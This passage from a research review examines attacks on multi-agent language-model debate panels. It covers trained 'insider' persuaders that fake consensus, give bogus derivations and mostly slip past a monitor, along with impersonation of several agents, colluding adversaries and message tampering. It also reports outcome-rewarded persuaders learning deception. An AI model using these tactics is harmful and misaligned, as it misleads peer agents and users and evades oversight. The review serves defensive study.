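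The researchers then told the models to use eleven tactics from psychology, including flattery, repetition, appeals to authority and sheer number of arguments. Several of these raised the success rate, but none worked best on every kind of fact. GPT-4o accepted the false claim that Roth had worked in Paris when the persuader appealed to authority by posing as a recognised scholar and citing a journal study, but not when it gave a long list of arguments. The list worked better on a false claim about the official language of the Royal Society of British Artists.

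Ju, Chen and colleagues paired messages that had changed the listener's answer with messages on the same fact that had failed. They trained three open models on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the better output in each pair. After training on 3,000 facts, the models were more persuasive with most of the tactics and used a wider range of them without being told which to choose.

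Bozdag and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader, P-RL, with reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. According to Ju and colleagues, P-RL was trained on 717 TruthfulQA questions over about 52,000 live episodes. It reasons privately before each message and has no length limit. ToMAP, by Han, Liu and You (2026), adds a component that predicts what the listener is thinking. Kim and Cho also use reinforcement learning in *GOODLIAR*, but they aim to change a model's basic beliefs, such as its acceptance of mathematical truths.

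A reward for winning can teach a model to deceive even if nobody tells it to. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that persuaders rewarded only for the outcome learned dishonest shortcuts, and that training could make them worse at detecting fabricated claims. The researchers tried giving the model guidance on honest persuasion and training it first on examples with no dishonest tactics, but neither held up well under further reinforcement learning. In some cases the model correctly identified the prohibited tactics in its private reasoning but still used them in its message. Someone training an adversary this way would therefore not need to ask it to invent evidence.

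### A debate that writes misleading evidence

In *Debate to Deceive*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a debate to write misleading passages, which they then place in the evidence that a single fact-checking model reads. The attack targets that model, not a debate, and both debaters work for the attacker. One defends the true label of the claim being checked and the other defends the opposite label, so that the second has to improve its case against objections.

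The debaters choose between appeals to logic, emotion and credibility, and learn which to use from a judge's scores and from the quality and cost of the text. The researchers treat the choice as a game like rock-paper-scissors and assume, without deriving it, that each kind of appeal beats one of the others and loses to the third.

Huang, Liang and colleagues report that the passages outperformed earlier attacks on four fact-checking benchmarks and got past most defences. An adversary on a panel could presumably use such a passage as background text. But the fact-checking model had no peers to object to it, so these results are weak evidence of how a panel would respond.

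### Imitating the honest agents

Unlike a single listener, the honest agents on a panel also influence one another. Ju and colleagues therefore train their insider on whole debates.

Practicing on the real panel would be slow and conspicuous, so they first train a stand-in for the honest agents, called a world model. It is a smaller language model trained on 11,528 recorded debates to write the message and answer an honest agent would give after reading a given set of messages. With three copies replacing the honest agents, they can simulate an entire debate without contacting the real ones.

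The world model imitates the real agents closely, at least for this panel. From the second round on, it gave the same answer as the real agent 82.7% of the time. A real agent asked again in the same situation repeated its answer only 84.7% of the time, which is about the best any imitation could do. Predicting the previous round's majority answer was right 76.3% of the time.

The difference is larger when an honest agent changes its answer, which is the case that matters most to an adversary. In those cases, the world model predicted the new answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the majority rule. A simpler model that was given the agents' earlier positions but not their messages was right about 46% of the time, so reading the arguments evidently helps a great deal in predicting when an agent will switch.

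The world model also had the honest agents' instructions, which an outsider might lack. In the game where agents try to meet at one position, Ju and colleagues trained a version that had to infer each agent's character from its behaviour. It predicted 29% of first moves correctly, compared with 59% for a version that had the instructions. From the second round on, its accuracy was within three percentage points of the other version's. Hiding the instructions may therefore protect a panel only briefly.

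### Training the insider and choosing its messages

The insider starts as an ordinary copy of Qwen3-4B with instructions to defend the target answer. Its training has three stages.

1. The insider writes several candidate arguments for situations taken from recorded debates. The world model predicts how the honest agents would respond to each, and DPO makes the more effective arguments more likely.
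2. The insider practises by reinforcement learning in debates simulated by the world model. It earns a reward whenever the honest agents' average belief in the target rises, and a larger one if their majority ends on it. Small penalties discourage garbled, overlong or repetitive messages.
3. The insider debates the real agents on the training questions. At each turn it writes eight candidates, the world model ranks them, and DPO again makes the best more likely than the worst.

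In the test debates, the insider still writes eight candidates per turn and sends only one. For each candidate a, the world model predicts how likely each of the three honest agents is to give the target answer in the next round, and the score is

score(a) = [P₁(target) + P₂(target) + P₃(target)] ÷ 3.

The agent chooses the message with the highest score. Ju and colleagues call this planning, although the agent looks only one round ahead. Unlike the 2024 version of Best-of-N, this method doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

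A candidate message can have the highest average probability of persuading the agents and still be less likely than another to win a majority. Suppose one message would give the three agents probabilities of 100%, 25% and 25% of choosing the target, and another would give 70%, 70% and 0%. The first has the higher average, 50% to 47%. But if the agents answer independently, the first persuades at least two of them 44% of the time, and the second does so 49% of the time. Selecting messages by their chance of winning a majority might therefore do slightly more damage than the rule tested.

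The method uses far fewer live debates than P-RL did. The third stage took 2,882, and Ju and colleagues estimate that about 3,000 recorded debates are enough to train the world model. A world model trained on that smaller set predicted answers almost as well as one trained on the full set and was about as useful for choosing messages. But they did not train a new insider against it, so the estimate for the whole attack is less certain.

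### Results against the panel

The insider and the two versions of Best-of-N each faced the same three honest copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the same 400 MMLU-Pro questions. The insider had not trained on any of these questions. The agents debated for three rounds, then the honest agents read the last messages and submitted final answers. Ju and colleagues ran each question three times, for a total of 1,200 debates per adversary. For each question, they picked the target answer at random from the wrong options.

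| Adversary | Honest agents' accuracy | Monitor identifies the adversary | Honest majority picks the target and monitor misses the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | – | – |
| ToMAP | 60.1% | 59.6% | 21.1% |
| Persuader by Ju, Chen and colleagues | 53.5% | 40.2% | 36.9% |
| P-RL | 42.8% | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Insider | 25.4% | 13.0% | 68.5% |

The last column shows that the insider steered the panel toward the target answer. The 68.5% figure counts only debates in which the honest majority chose the target and the monitor failed to catch the insider, so the majority chose the target in at least that share of debates. It was correct in 25.6% of debates and failed in the other 74.4%, which means at least 92% of its failures were on the target answer. An adversary that only caused confusion would have spread the errors over the other wrong options, of which an MMLU-Pro question can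 have up to eight.

The panel's one suggestible agent made the attack easier but can't account for the whole loss. The three agents averaged 25.4% accuracy, so the other two could have averaged at most 38.1%, even if the suggestible agent had ended wrong on every question. Those two had instructions to balance their own reasoning against the others' arguments, as a normal debate prompt might require.

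The reply format probably also helped the insider. Honest agents could write only a one-to-three-sentence argument and an option letter, so they had little room to check a calculation before answering. Reasoning at length made listeners more resistant to persuasion in tests by Zhao and colleagues, so a panel with more room to reason might also be more resistant.

### What each part of the training adds

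Ju and colleagues measured the honest agents' accuracy after each stage of training, with planning added last.

| Version of the insider | Honest agents' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 61.0% |
| After the first DPO stage | 57.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45.4% |
| After practice with the real agents | 31.9% |
| With planning as well | 25.4% |

Training caused most of the loss in accuracy. Planning with an untrained adversary lowered accuracy only from 61.0% to 55.2%, while a trained adversary without planning lowered it to 31.9%. The largest drop, 13.5 points, came from practice with the real agents. Simulation also helped, but an attacker without access to those agents would have had a much weaker adversary.

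Planning also strengthened other persuaders. When P-RL used the world model to choose among eight short messages, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 46.4% to 37.7%. The persuader by Ju, Chen and colleagues gained about four points in the same way. So an accurate model of the panel is useful even to an adversary that never trained against that panel.

The reported results differ by only about one point between repeated tests, but those tests reran debates with the same trained insider. Ju and colleagues report a single training run for this version, and its progress was uneven. After 40 rounds of updates, the insider was slightly less effective than before reinforcement learning began. Another run might produce a noticeably stronger or weaker insider.

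### Comparison on other questions

The main comparison favours the insider over P-RL, which trained on TruthfulQA but not MMLU-Pro and uses an older, slightly smaller base model. Ju and colleagues therefore compared the two on 50 TruthfulQA questions that neither had trained on, and on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions also outside their training. The table shows the honest agents' accuracy.

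| Adversary | TruthfulQA, 50 questions | MedQA, 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| P-RL, one short message per turn | 28.7% | 56.0% |
| P-RL, full form | 29.8% | 45.3% |
| P-RL with planning | 20.4% | 44.9% |
| Insider without planning | 25.6% | 43.9% |
| Insider with planning | 18.9% | 33.7% |

The 17-point gap between the insider and P-RL on MMLU-Pro partly reflects the choice of questions. On the few questions of the kind P-RL trained on, there is no clear difference between the two. On MedQA, the insider leads by 11 to 12 points when both send messages the same way. The full form of P-RL nearly matches the insider without planning, but its messages average 571 words, compared with 118 for the insider with planning.

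Even on MedQA, the insider kept an advantage over P-RL because it had practised on these honest agents and an imitation of them, while P-RL was used as released. The comparison shows the value of preparing for a known panel, but it can't separate that from the value of the training method.

The insider's skill carried over to unfamiliar subjects. It lowered the honest agents' accuracy from 57.7% to 20.1% on graduate-level science questions, and from 74.8% to 22.3% on a set of logic questions. Across four question sets outside its training, it cut the number of correct answers by 60% to 70%. Rewording the honest agents' instructions helped them only slightly. Under two paraphrases, the insider kept 89% and 94% of its original effect.

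### Transfer to other models

The evidence about other honest models comes only from the game in which agents try to meet at one position. Ju and colleagues trained a separate insider for this game, without planning, and tested it unchanged on six other models. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed. The last column gives the lowest agreement rate with any other adversary, including those given only instructions and those that chose positions by a fixed rule.

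| Honest agents | No attack | Insider | Best other adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5% | 20.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6% | 26.9% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 92.1% | 28.8% | 50.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 93.6% | 47.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 52.7% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94.1% | 75.3% | 73.8% |

The insider was the strongest adversary against four of the models. Against Gemma-3-12B, reinforcement learning did not make the insider more effective. Agreement was 75.3% with the trained insider, 75.1% with the insider before reinforcement learning, and 78.5% with an adversary that chose positions at random. Gemma's ability to coordinate without an attack doesn't explain its result, because several of the more vulnerable models coordinated about as well.

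The effect persisted in larger groups and longer games. With four to eight honest agents and up to 50 rounds, 62% to 66% of games with an insider ended without agreement, compared with 35% to 48% of games without one.

It is unknown whether the debating insider would do as well against honest agents built on another model. Preventing agents from choosing the same number is a different task from making them give up a correct answer, so a model's results on one may not predict its results on the other. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that the world model is trained for a specific panel and that the attack's effectiveness varies across models.

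They also leave several set-ups for later work, including cooperating insiders, debates decided by a judge, panels of different models and agents with tools. Tools could help a lot with calculations, since an honest agent could run the sum and ignore the argument. The insider also never trained against a defence. Three filters only partly blocked it, while retraining the honest agents removed most of the loss.

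### How the monitor missed the insider

The monitor was another copy of Qwen3.5-9B, with its thinking mode switched off. After each debate, it read the question and the three rounds of discussion, then either named one agent as the adversary or judged all four honest. It had no access to the correct answer. Its instructions included a warning that honest agents can make mistakes and change their minds.

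The monitor identified the insider in 13.0% of debates and P-RL in 58.7%. In clean debates, where every accusation was wrong, it accused an agent 20.5% of the time. That rate counts accusations against any of the four agents, while a correct identification has to name the right one. If the false accusations were spread evenly, each agent would be accused in about 5% of clean debates. The monitor therefore identified the insider only slightly more often than it would have by chance.

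Such a monitor would be little use in practice against this insider. If half of all debates contained the insider, the monitor would make at least 20.5 false accusations for every 13 correct ones, so at most 39% of its accusations would be right. With P-RL in place of the insider, up to 74% could be right. If insiders were rare, almost every accusation would be false.

The monitor identified P-RL even more often, in 63.8% of the MMLU-Pro debates, when P-RL had to send one short message per turn, so its long messages don't explain the high detection rate. Planning made the insider's attack more effective and lowered its detection rate from 18.8% to 13.0%.

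One plausible reason is that the monitor and the honest agents were the same model. An argument that convinces three copies of Qwen3.5-9B may well convince a fourth. The insider's answer also no longer stands out once the whole panel has adopted the target answer. Ju and colleagues did not test a stronger monitor or one that could work out the answer before reading the debate, and either might do better.

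### What the insider writes

Ju and colleagues describe three behaviors that the insider learned in training. It presents a derivation that seems to lead to the target, confidently states that the target is correct, and claims that the group has already agreed on it.

The derivations don't have to be sound to persuade the group. In one debate about a differential equation, the insider had to solve 2r² + 3r − 2 = 0. The roots are 1/2 and −2, but it gave them as 1 and −2 and then asserted that its analysis led to the target. Substituting r = 1 gives 3 instead of 0, so a quick check would have exposed the mistake. All three honest agents still submitted the target as their final answer.

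In an even simpler case, the question was what Python's sum function returns for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The insider wrote out the addition with a total of 12. A neutral honest agent had already answered 10, and two of its peers, a majority, supported that answer. It still switched to 12 and said it agreed with the insider's calculation. The agent could surely add four small numbers, but it accepted a wrong answer that looked like a finished calculation.

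In that debate, the insider also declared a final consensus on 12. It wrote this message in the first round, before any agent had seen another's answer, so there was no consensus to report.

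## False majorities, cooperating adversaries and altered messages

The insider in the last example falsely announced a consensus. An adversary can make such a claim more believable by making several agents appear to support the target answer. It can pose as several agents, control more than one agent, or change the messages that other agents receive.

### One agent that appears to be several

In *MAD-SPEAR*, Cui and Du (2025) describe an attack in which one compromised agent sends a single message that looks like several. In the debates they attacked, the program puts the same short label before each peer's response. The compromised agent copies that label inside its own message, so an honest agent reads what seem to be three separate solutions with the same wrong answer. The message also presents that answer as certain and widely supported.

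An attacker can steer an agent it doesn't own. Cui and Du assume it does so by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a résumé.

A Sybil attack is the use of many false identities. In its classical form, one party registers under many names, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains. The number of accounts can already be a poor guide to the number of independent parties. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. MAD-Spear has an effect similar to a Sybil attack without adding any accounts.

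The attack exploits conformity, which grows with the number of peers that agree on an answer. An honest agent can't easily tell three such peers from one that repeats itself. Cui and Du express the balance of voices as

e = (agents with the correct answer) − (agents with a wrong answer + L),

where L is the number of false voices.

Most of their tests used four agents, one of them compromised, with L = 2. If all three honest agents start with the correct answer, e is 2 without the false voices and 3 − (1 + 2) = 0 with them. Cui and Du write that the attack pushes e below zero, but with these numbers that happens only if an honest agent starts out wrong. Even when e is 0, each honest agent reads two correct responses and three wrong ones, because the messages from its peers don't include its own answer.

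### Losses under MAD-Spear

The mixed panel in these tests combined a compromised agent, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with copies of moonshot-v1-32k, which does not reason at length. The questions came from GSM-Ranges, a set of word problems with six levels of numerical difficulty, and from the logical fallacies part of MMLU. The table shows the panel's accuracy.

| Questions and panel | No attack | MAD-Spear |
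|---|---|---|
| GSM-Ranges level 4, mixed panel | 100% | 26.67% |
| Logical fallacies, mixed panel | 86.67% | 46.67% |
| Logical fallacies, all Qwen1.5-32B | 94% | 78% |

The mixed panel's percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each test may have used as few as 15 questions. The losses on that panel are too large to be explained by chance, but their exact size is uncertain.

The choice of compromised agent explains part of the damage. Without an attack, the mixed panel averaged 93.33% on the word problems, while a panel of four moonshot agents averaged about 60%. Compromising DeepSeek-R1 therefore also deprived the mixed panel of its best problem-solver. The attack seems to have done further harm, since the mixed panel under attack averaged about 43% on levels 3 and 4, the easier half of the problems.

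Cui and Du then tested one compromised agent on a panel of six on level 3. They report that the attack was no less effective than with one compromised agent in four. Their count can't explain this, because the correct voices still outnumber the wrong ones if the five honest agents start out right. In that case, e is 5 − 3 = 2 with two false voices and 5 − 4 = 1 with three. Cui and Du attribute the result to the assurances in the message, which keep the honest agents believing the wrong answer.

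The experiments don't separate the effects of the false voices, the claims of certainty and the long, plausible solutions, because MAD-Spear used all three together. The comparison attack, which tries to trap an agent in a loop, produced errors on only 6.67% of problems at levels 3 and 4, against 56.66% for MAD-Spear. But a loop gives the other agents no wrong answer to adopt, so a better comparison would be an agent that gives the same wrong solution once, under its own label.

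MAD-Spear also does not steer the debate in the strict sense. The compromised agent derived its wrong answer from its own solution, so nobody had chosen that answer before the debate, and Cui and Du counted any wrong final answer as a success.

More debate did not help the honest agents, and on level 3 their accuracy was lower after four rounds than after three. Output on levels 3 and 4 rose from about 27,000 to 85,000 tokens, partly because honest agents kept rechecking their work when their peers seemed to disagree. Cui and Du observed that reasoning models trusted their own first answers more and resisted better, so the moonshot agents were probably easier to mislead than a panel of reasoning models.

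They also describe a combined attack in which someone blocks honest agents' messages while the compromised agent adds false ones. The honest agents may not notice the missing messages because the false ones bring the total to the expected number. If the attacker blocks one honest message on the four-agent panel, an honest agent reads one correct response and three wrong ones. A panel that saves money by having each agent read only some of its peers could have the same weakness, because each honest agent has fewer genuine messages to weigh against the false ones.

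### Several adversaries with one target

Two adversaries who each hold a seat in the debate can support each other without impersonating anyone. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they gain by coordinating. The panel had two adversaries and three honest agents in a tree-shaped network, who debated for three rounds before a majority vote. It was tested on 400 questions from each of MMLU, CommonsenseQA and LogiQA, a test of logical inference.

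The adversaries have no fixed roles. In each round, an adversary reads its ally's latest message and judges how persuasive it is. If the message is persuasive, the adversary endorses it, which creates an appearance of agreement. Otherwise, the adversary offers a new argument for the same wrong answer.

Luo and colleagues compared this pair with two independent adversaries that also defended the target but were not told to coordinate. The table gives averages over the three question sets, calculated from their results.

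| Model | Accuracy, independent | Accuracy, cooperating | Target chosen, independent | Target chosen, cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 59.4% | 56.2% | 36.0% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 29.5% | 17.9% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.1% | 16.9% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 35.7% | 30.3% | 61.4% | 67.2% |

Cooperation among the adversaries lowered accuracy by 5.34 percentage points from 35.67%, a relative drop of about 15%. Luo and colleagues give the relative drop as 5.34%, which is actually the difference in percentage points. Most of the drop came from GPT-5-Nano. GPT-3.5's accuracy was already too low to fall much further, and Qwen-Plus lost about three points.

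The adversaries' own votes can't explain the gain, because they cast two votes for the target in both conditions. Those votes do inflate success in both, since the target then needs only one honest vote for a majority of the five. Luo and colleagues give no accuracy for a panel without adversaries, so the total damage is unknown.

The same tests included an attack from *GroupGuard* (2026) in which colluding agents coordinate through the public conversation. They can repeatedly endorse one another or jointly discredit one honest agent, whether or not that agent is right. Under this attack, the panel chose the target answer on 64.2% of questions, about halfway between the rates in the other two conditions.

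Agreeing on a target may matter more than coordinating the arguments for it. In the *MADBench* test with three adversaries on a panel of five, a language model called the orchestrator read the final responses and decided the answer. Adversaries that shared a wrong answer overturned 28.30% of the results that had been correct without an attack, compared with 11.32% when each adversary chose its own. The two honest agents evidently resisted better when the other three contradicted one another, as in the conformity tests by Zhu and colleagues.

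These percentages correspond to 15 and 6 out of 53 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A single adversary has nobody to cooperate with, yet the two versions still scored 14.81% and 7.55% with only one. Some of the difference must therefore come from chance or from how the adversary gets its wrong answer.

The correct answer to one benchmark question was *Avatar*, and three cooperating adversaries argued for *Endgame*. Both honest agents began with the correct answer, but after the exchange one called the question inconclusive and the other called it ambiguous. This doubt was enough for the orchestrator to choose *Endgame*, even though neither honest agent had adopted that answer.

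Newer models were much more resistant. Three cooperating adversaries overturned 6.90% of results with GPT-5 in every role and 3.28% (two of 61 questions) with GPT-6 Astra.

*MADBench* also tested adversaries that sent different answers to different peers. This is a serious form of Byzantine fault in classical distributed systems, but here it overturned only 5.66% of results, probably because the conflicting messages kept any single wrong answer from gaining much support. A program that sends each agent's message unchanged to every peer would rule out this attack.

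### Altered messages

The adversaries described so far write their own messages. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle, in which an attacker outside the panel controls the messages going to one agent, the victim. The attacker knows the task but not the network or the models, and it can't interfere with the other agents or their messages.

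An outside language model reads each message on its way to the victim and writes instructions meant to make the victim serve the attacker's goal. In later rounds, it checks how well the earlier instructions have worked and revises them. The victim then presents the attacker's case as its own, so the other agents in effect face an adversary among the debaters.

In the test closest to a debate, three GPT-4o agents, all connected to one another, spoke in a fixed order, and a language model acting as judge drew the final answer from the whole discussion. When the agents were built with AutoGen, a toolkit for multi-agent systems, and the second speaker was the victim, the attack succeeded on 43.9% of MMLU biology questions and 50.9% of physics questions. With another toolkit, Camel, the biology result was either 48.7% or 68.2%, because the figures for two of the networks appear to be swapped between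 tables.

When the victim spoke last, the attack's success rate on the biology questions rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. No other agent could reply before the judge decided. This advantage would not arise if all agents wrote their final messages at the same time.

These rates don't show how often a panel accepts a plausible wrong answer. The attacker tried to shift the answer letter four places along the alphabet, so B became F, which was not an option. An agent could still believe B was correct and just be following an odd instruction about how to report it. Agents might also resist a visibly invalid letter more than a believable wrong option, so the rates could overstate or understate how often plausible wrong answers succeed.

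More forceful instructions did succeed more often. He and colleagues wrote three versions, each claiming more expertise and evidence, and insisting more strongly, than the last. On the biology questions in the same network, the three versions succeeded 13.6%, 30.3% and 43.9% of the time, respectively.

In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2026), Yan, Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who controls some of the links between agents and has time to observe the system. Their attack, MAST, intercepts messages, changes them and sends them on. It keeps the changed messages close to the originals, which makes them harder to detect.

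MAST trains a small language model to plan changes to messages over several rounds. The researchers explored many sequences of changes in a simulated system, and another model estimated how much harm each step did. They then used DPO to make the small model more likely to choose the more harmful steps. The trained model sets an overall goal, divides it into smaller steps, and can leave the messages unchanged in a given round.

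In the debate test, three copies of Llama-3.1-70B discussed MMLU questions as equals, and a judge gave the final answer. The table shows each attack's success rate. The adversary that takes an ordinary seat in the debate follows the method of Amayuelas and colleagues.

| Subject | Ordinary seat | Agent-in-the-Middle | MAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 37.2% | 64.2% | 80.8% |
| Biology | 39.5% | 57.8% | 78.5% |
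| Mathematics | 44.9% | 61.3% | 76.7% |

The columns measure different kinds of success. Yan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the attacker's goal appears in the final output, and MAST chooses its own goal after seeing the task. That goal may be easier than making a panel accept one particular wrong option, so MAST's 77% to 81% success rate does not measure how often it can steer a panel to a given wrong answer.

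Controlling the links was also not enough without training. Across all three MMLU subjects and three kinds of network, MAST succeeded 80.7% of the time with training and 36.3% without it. The ordinary-seat adversary, also untrained, averaged 43.8% in the same settings.

### What message security would stop

An adversary in an ordinary debater's seat controls only its own message and answer. The table compares this with the access each attack needs.

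| Attack | Access needed | Would encryption and signatures stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| MAD-Spear | One seat, or a way to influence what one agent reads, in a program that lets a message imitate other agents' labels | No |
| Cooperating adversaries | Two or more seats, and knowledge of each other's messages | No |
| Agent-in-the-Middle | Control of the messages to one agent | Yes, if the victim checks who wrote each message and whether it has changed |
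| MAST | Control of some links between agents | Yes, under the same condition |

A digital signature lets the recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it since. Encryption between machines protects less if a relay decrypts messages before passing them on, because whoever controls the relay can change them. Neither measure stops an attacker from blocking a message, but the program can detect that one is missing if it knows which agents should have replied.

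The attacks tested by Yan and colleagues and by He and colleagues require an attacker who can intercept messages, which many panels would not allow. Yan and colleagues note that toolkits such as AutoGen mainly run agents inside one software environment, where messages pass by function calls rather than over a network. To alter them, an attacker would have to break into the program itself, and might then be able to change the final answer directly. In *MADBench*, an adversary given control of the orchestrator overturned every correct result.

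Checking identities also helps against an impostor that answers in another agent's place. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes systems that recognise an agent only by its position in the workflow. If a call fails and the program retries it, another process can reply from that position and pass for the original agent. In 45 recorded runs, agents retried failed tool calls without checking that they had reached the same endpoint.

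MAD-Spear would get past all of these checks. The compromised agent is a real member of the panel and sends its own message, so its signature would be valid. Cui and Du therefore expect standard defences against Sybil attacks to be largely ineffective. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for messages that carry evidence for their claims, points out that authentication proves who sent a message but not whether its content is true. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) notes that authentication can stop an impostor on the network but not an attacker with a legitimate identity.

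The program that runs the debate is better placed to stop the false voices. It can identify which agent sent each block of text, so it can keep that text in one clearly marked place and remove anything that imitates another agent's label. In the debates by Ju and colleagues, each message appears under its agent's number and can be only a few sentences long, which leaves little room for invented peers. If the program also counts one answer per seat, the false voices add no votes. The compromised agent could still argue for its wrong answer and claim wide support, as any adversary in an ordinary seat can.

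No such fix exists for cooperating adversaries, because each is a participant in the debate and sends its own messages. They may not even need to state anything false. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes colluding agents that use open channels to mislead others by choosing and ordering true statements.

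## How the makeup of the panel changes the outcome

An adversary that is a legitimate member of the panel passes every check on who sent a message, so developers might try to make the panel itself harder to sway. They could add agents, run more rounds of debate, use stronger models or mix models from different families. The evidence is strongest for using stronger models and weakest for adding rounds, but the results depend considerably on the task.

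### More agents

In 2024, Amayuelas and colleagues repeated their TruthfulQA debates with panels of two to six agents, one of them an adversary. With two agents, accuracy was close to zero, because a lone honest agent can't outvote the adversary. Larger panels were more accurate, but their accuracy still fell by a similar proportion from round to round.

These two findings are compatible because an extra honest agent dilutes the adversary's vote without necessarily weakening its arguments. Suppose that each honest agent is right 80% of the time before the debate and 60% afterwards, that their errors are independent, and that the one adversary always votes wrong. On a panel of three, both honest agents must be right to win a majority, so accuracy falls from 64% to 36%. On a panel of five, at least three of the four honest agents must be right, and accuracy falls from 82% to 48%. The larger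 panel is more accurate before and after the debate, but its accuracy falls by 34 percentage points, compared with 28 for the smaller one.

This example assumes that the adversary persuades each agent as easily on a large panel as on a small one. But honest agents also read one another, and the opinion model described earlier predicts that the adversary's influence weakens as a fully connected panel grows. In the later tests by Zhang and colleagues, panels with more honest agents generally lost less accuracy, which supports that prediction.

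A larger panel offers less protection if the adversary can take more seats. On the five-agent GPT-4o panels in *MADBench*, cooperating adversaries overturned 14.81% of correct results with one seat, 16.98% with two and 28.30% with three. Most of the increase came with the third seat, which gave the adversaries a majority.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports much greater tolerance. In networks of seven language-model agents solving grade-school mathematics problems, consensus survived six malicious agents in most network shapes. Conventional agents, whose responses the researchers supplied, tolerated at most two or three. One honest agent can't outvote six, so either the malicious agents accepted correction or the procedure did more than count votes. The test was also favourable because models can easily check grade-school calculations.

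Without an adversary, adding agents brings modest gains. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports 53.4% accuracy on MATH problems with either two or four agents, and 57.0% with five. *L-MAD* (2026) reports a modest upward trend in legal reasoning as agents were added.

### Groups with no right answer to find

Larger groups did worse in the game that Berdoz and colleagues used to test agreement. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group tries to agree on one. In every round, the agents propose numbers, give reasons and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement is valid only if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

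In 600 games without an adversary, groups of four reached valid agreement 46.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for groups of sixteen. The choice of model mattered more. Qwen3-14B agents succeeded in 67.4% of games, while the smaller Qwen3-8B agents succeeded in 15.8%. The 14B agents also did better when their instructions did not mention possible adversaries (75.4%) than when they did (59.1%).

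The researchers then added one to four adversaries to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one adversary made valid agreement much rarer, mostly because games ran out of time.

The design of the game favours stalling. The adversaries had instructions to prevent agreement, not to promote a number of their own. With four adversaries among twelve agents, stopping takes eight votes, so if the adversaries all refuse, every honest agent must vote to stop. A debate with a fixed number of rounds and a final vote can't stall like this. The results are therefore a reason to worry about open-ended negotiation, but they are little evidence of whether a panel would resist a target answer.

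### Stronger models

*MADBench* gives the clearest evidence that stronger models make a panel harder to mislead. Three cooperating adversaries overturned far fewer results when every agent used GPT-6 Astra than when every agent used GPT-4o, even though the change also gave the adversaries a more capable model.

Much of the improvement probably came from the orchestrator, which decides the final answer. Even with GPT-4o, too few honest agents gave up a correct answer to account for most of the overturned results. GPT-6 Astra might also have played the adversary less readily, and the test did not separate this from better resistance.

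Model size helps more against a wrong majority when models reason before they answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) exposed twelve models to a unanimous wrong majority and found that step-by-step reasoning cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. With this reasoning, larger models conformed less (the correlation between size and conformity was −0.78). When the models answered immediately, the correlation was −0.47, which could be due to chance with only twelve models. In both conditions, each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest.

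*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that weaker models were easier to persuade. On questions the models had first answered correctly, switching on thinking mode lowered the rate of successful persuasion by an average of 3.4 points in one comparison and 10.4 in another.

But more capable models are not always better at resisting persuasion. In debates on grade-school mathematics without an adversary, Wynn and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave up correct answers far more often than either the stronger GPT-4o-mini or the weaker Mistral-7B.

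An adversary does not have to be the largest model on the panel. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), larger models were more persuasive on average, but mainly because of panels whose members were all the same. In panels that mixed sizes within a family, small Gemma and Llama models had at least as much influence as large ones. Small Qwen models had little influence on large ones. Small models' arguments also backfired more, leaving listeners more attached to their original opinion.

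Using several copies of a strong model may add little independent checking. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B in thinking mode with the older Qwen2.5-7B on hard MMLU questions. Alone, the thinking model answered 87.2% of the questions correctly and the older model 55.6%. After debate, however, a panel of copies of the thinking model was equivalent to only 1.02 independent agents, compared with 1.12 for the older model. The models are from different generations, so thinking may not explain the whole difference.

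### A strong model that reads deceptive advice

In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) varied the strength of one model in a mixture of agents, which is a layered system, not a debate. Three agents respond to a question, three more read those responses and write their own, and a final model writes the answer from the second set. No agent can revise an earlier response.

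One task used 500 hard questions about long passages, each with four options. The final model had no access to the passage, but the truthful agents had both the passage and the correct answer. A deceptive agent argued for an assigned wrong option and against the correct one. The table shows results with three sizes of Llama 3.1 as the final model.

| Final model | Accuracy, no deceptive agents | Accuracy, one of six deceptive | Target chosen, one of six deceptive | Accuracy, three of six deceptive |
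|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 98.2% | 71.8% | 12.8% | 23.0% |
| 70 billion | 97.4% | 87.8% | 9.4% | 39.2% |
| 405 billion | 99.0% | 91.8% | 3.6% | 43.0% |

Larger final models resisted deception better, though most of the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also chose the deceptive agent's target less often. With three deceptive agents, all three models did worse than they had with no advice.

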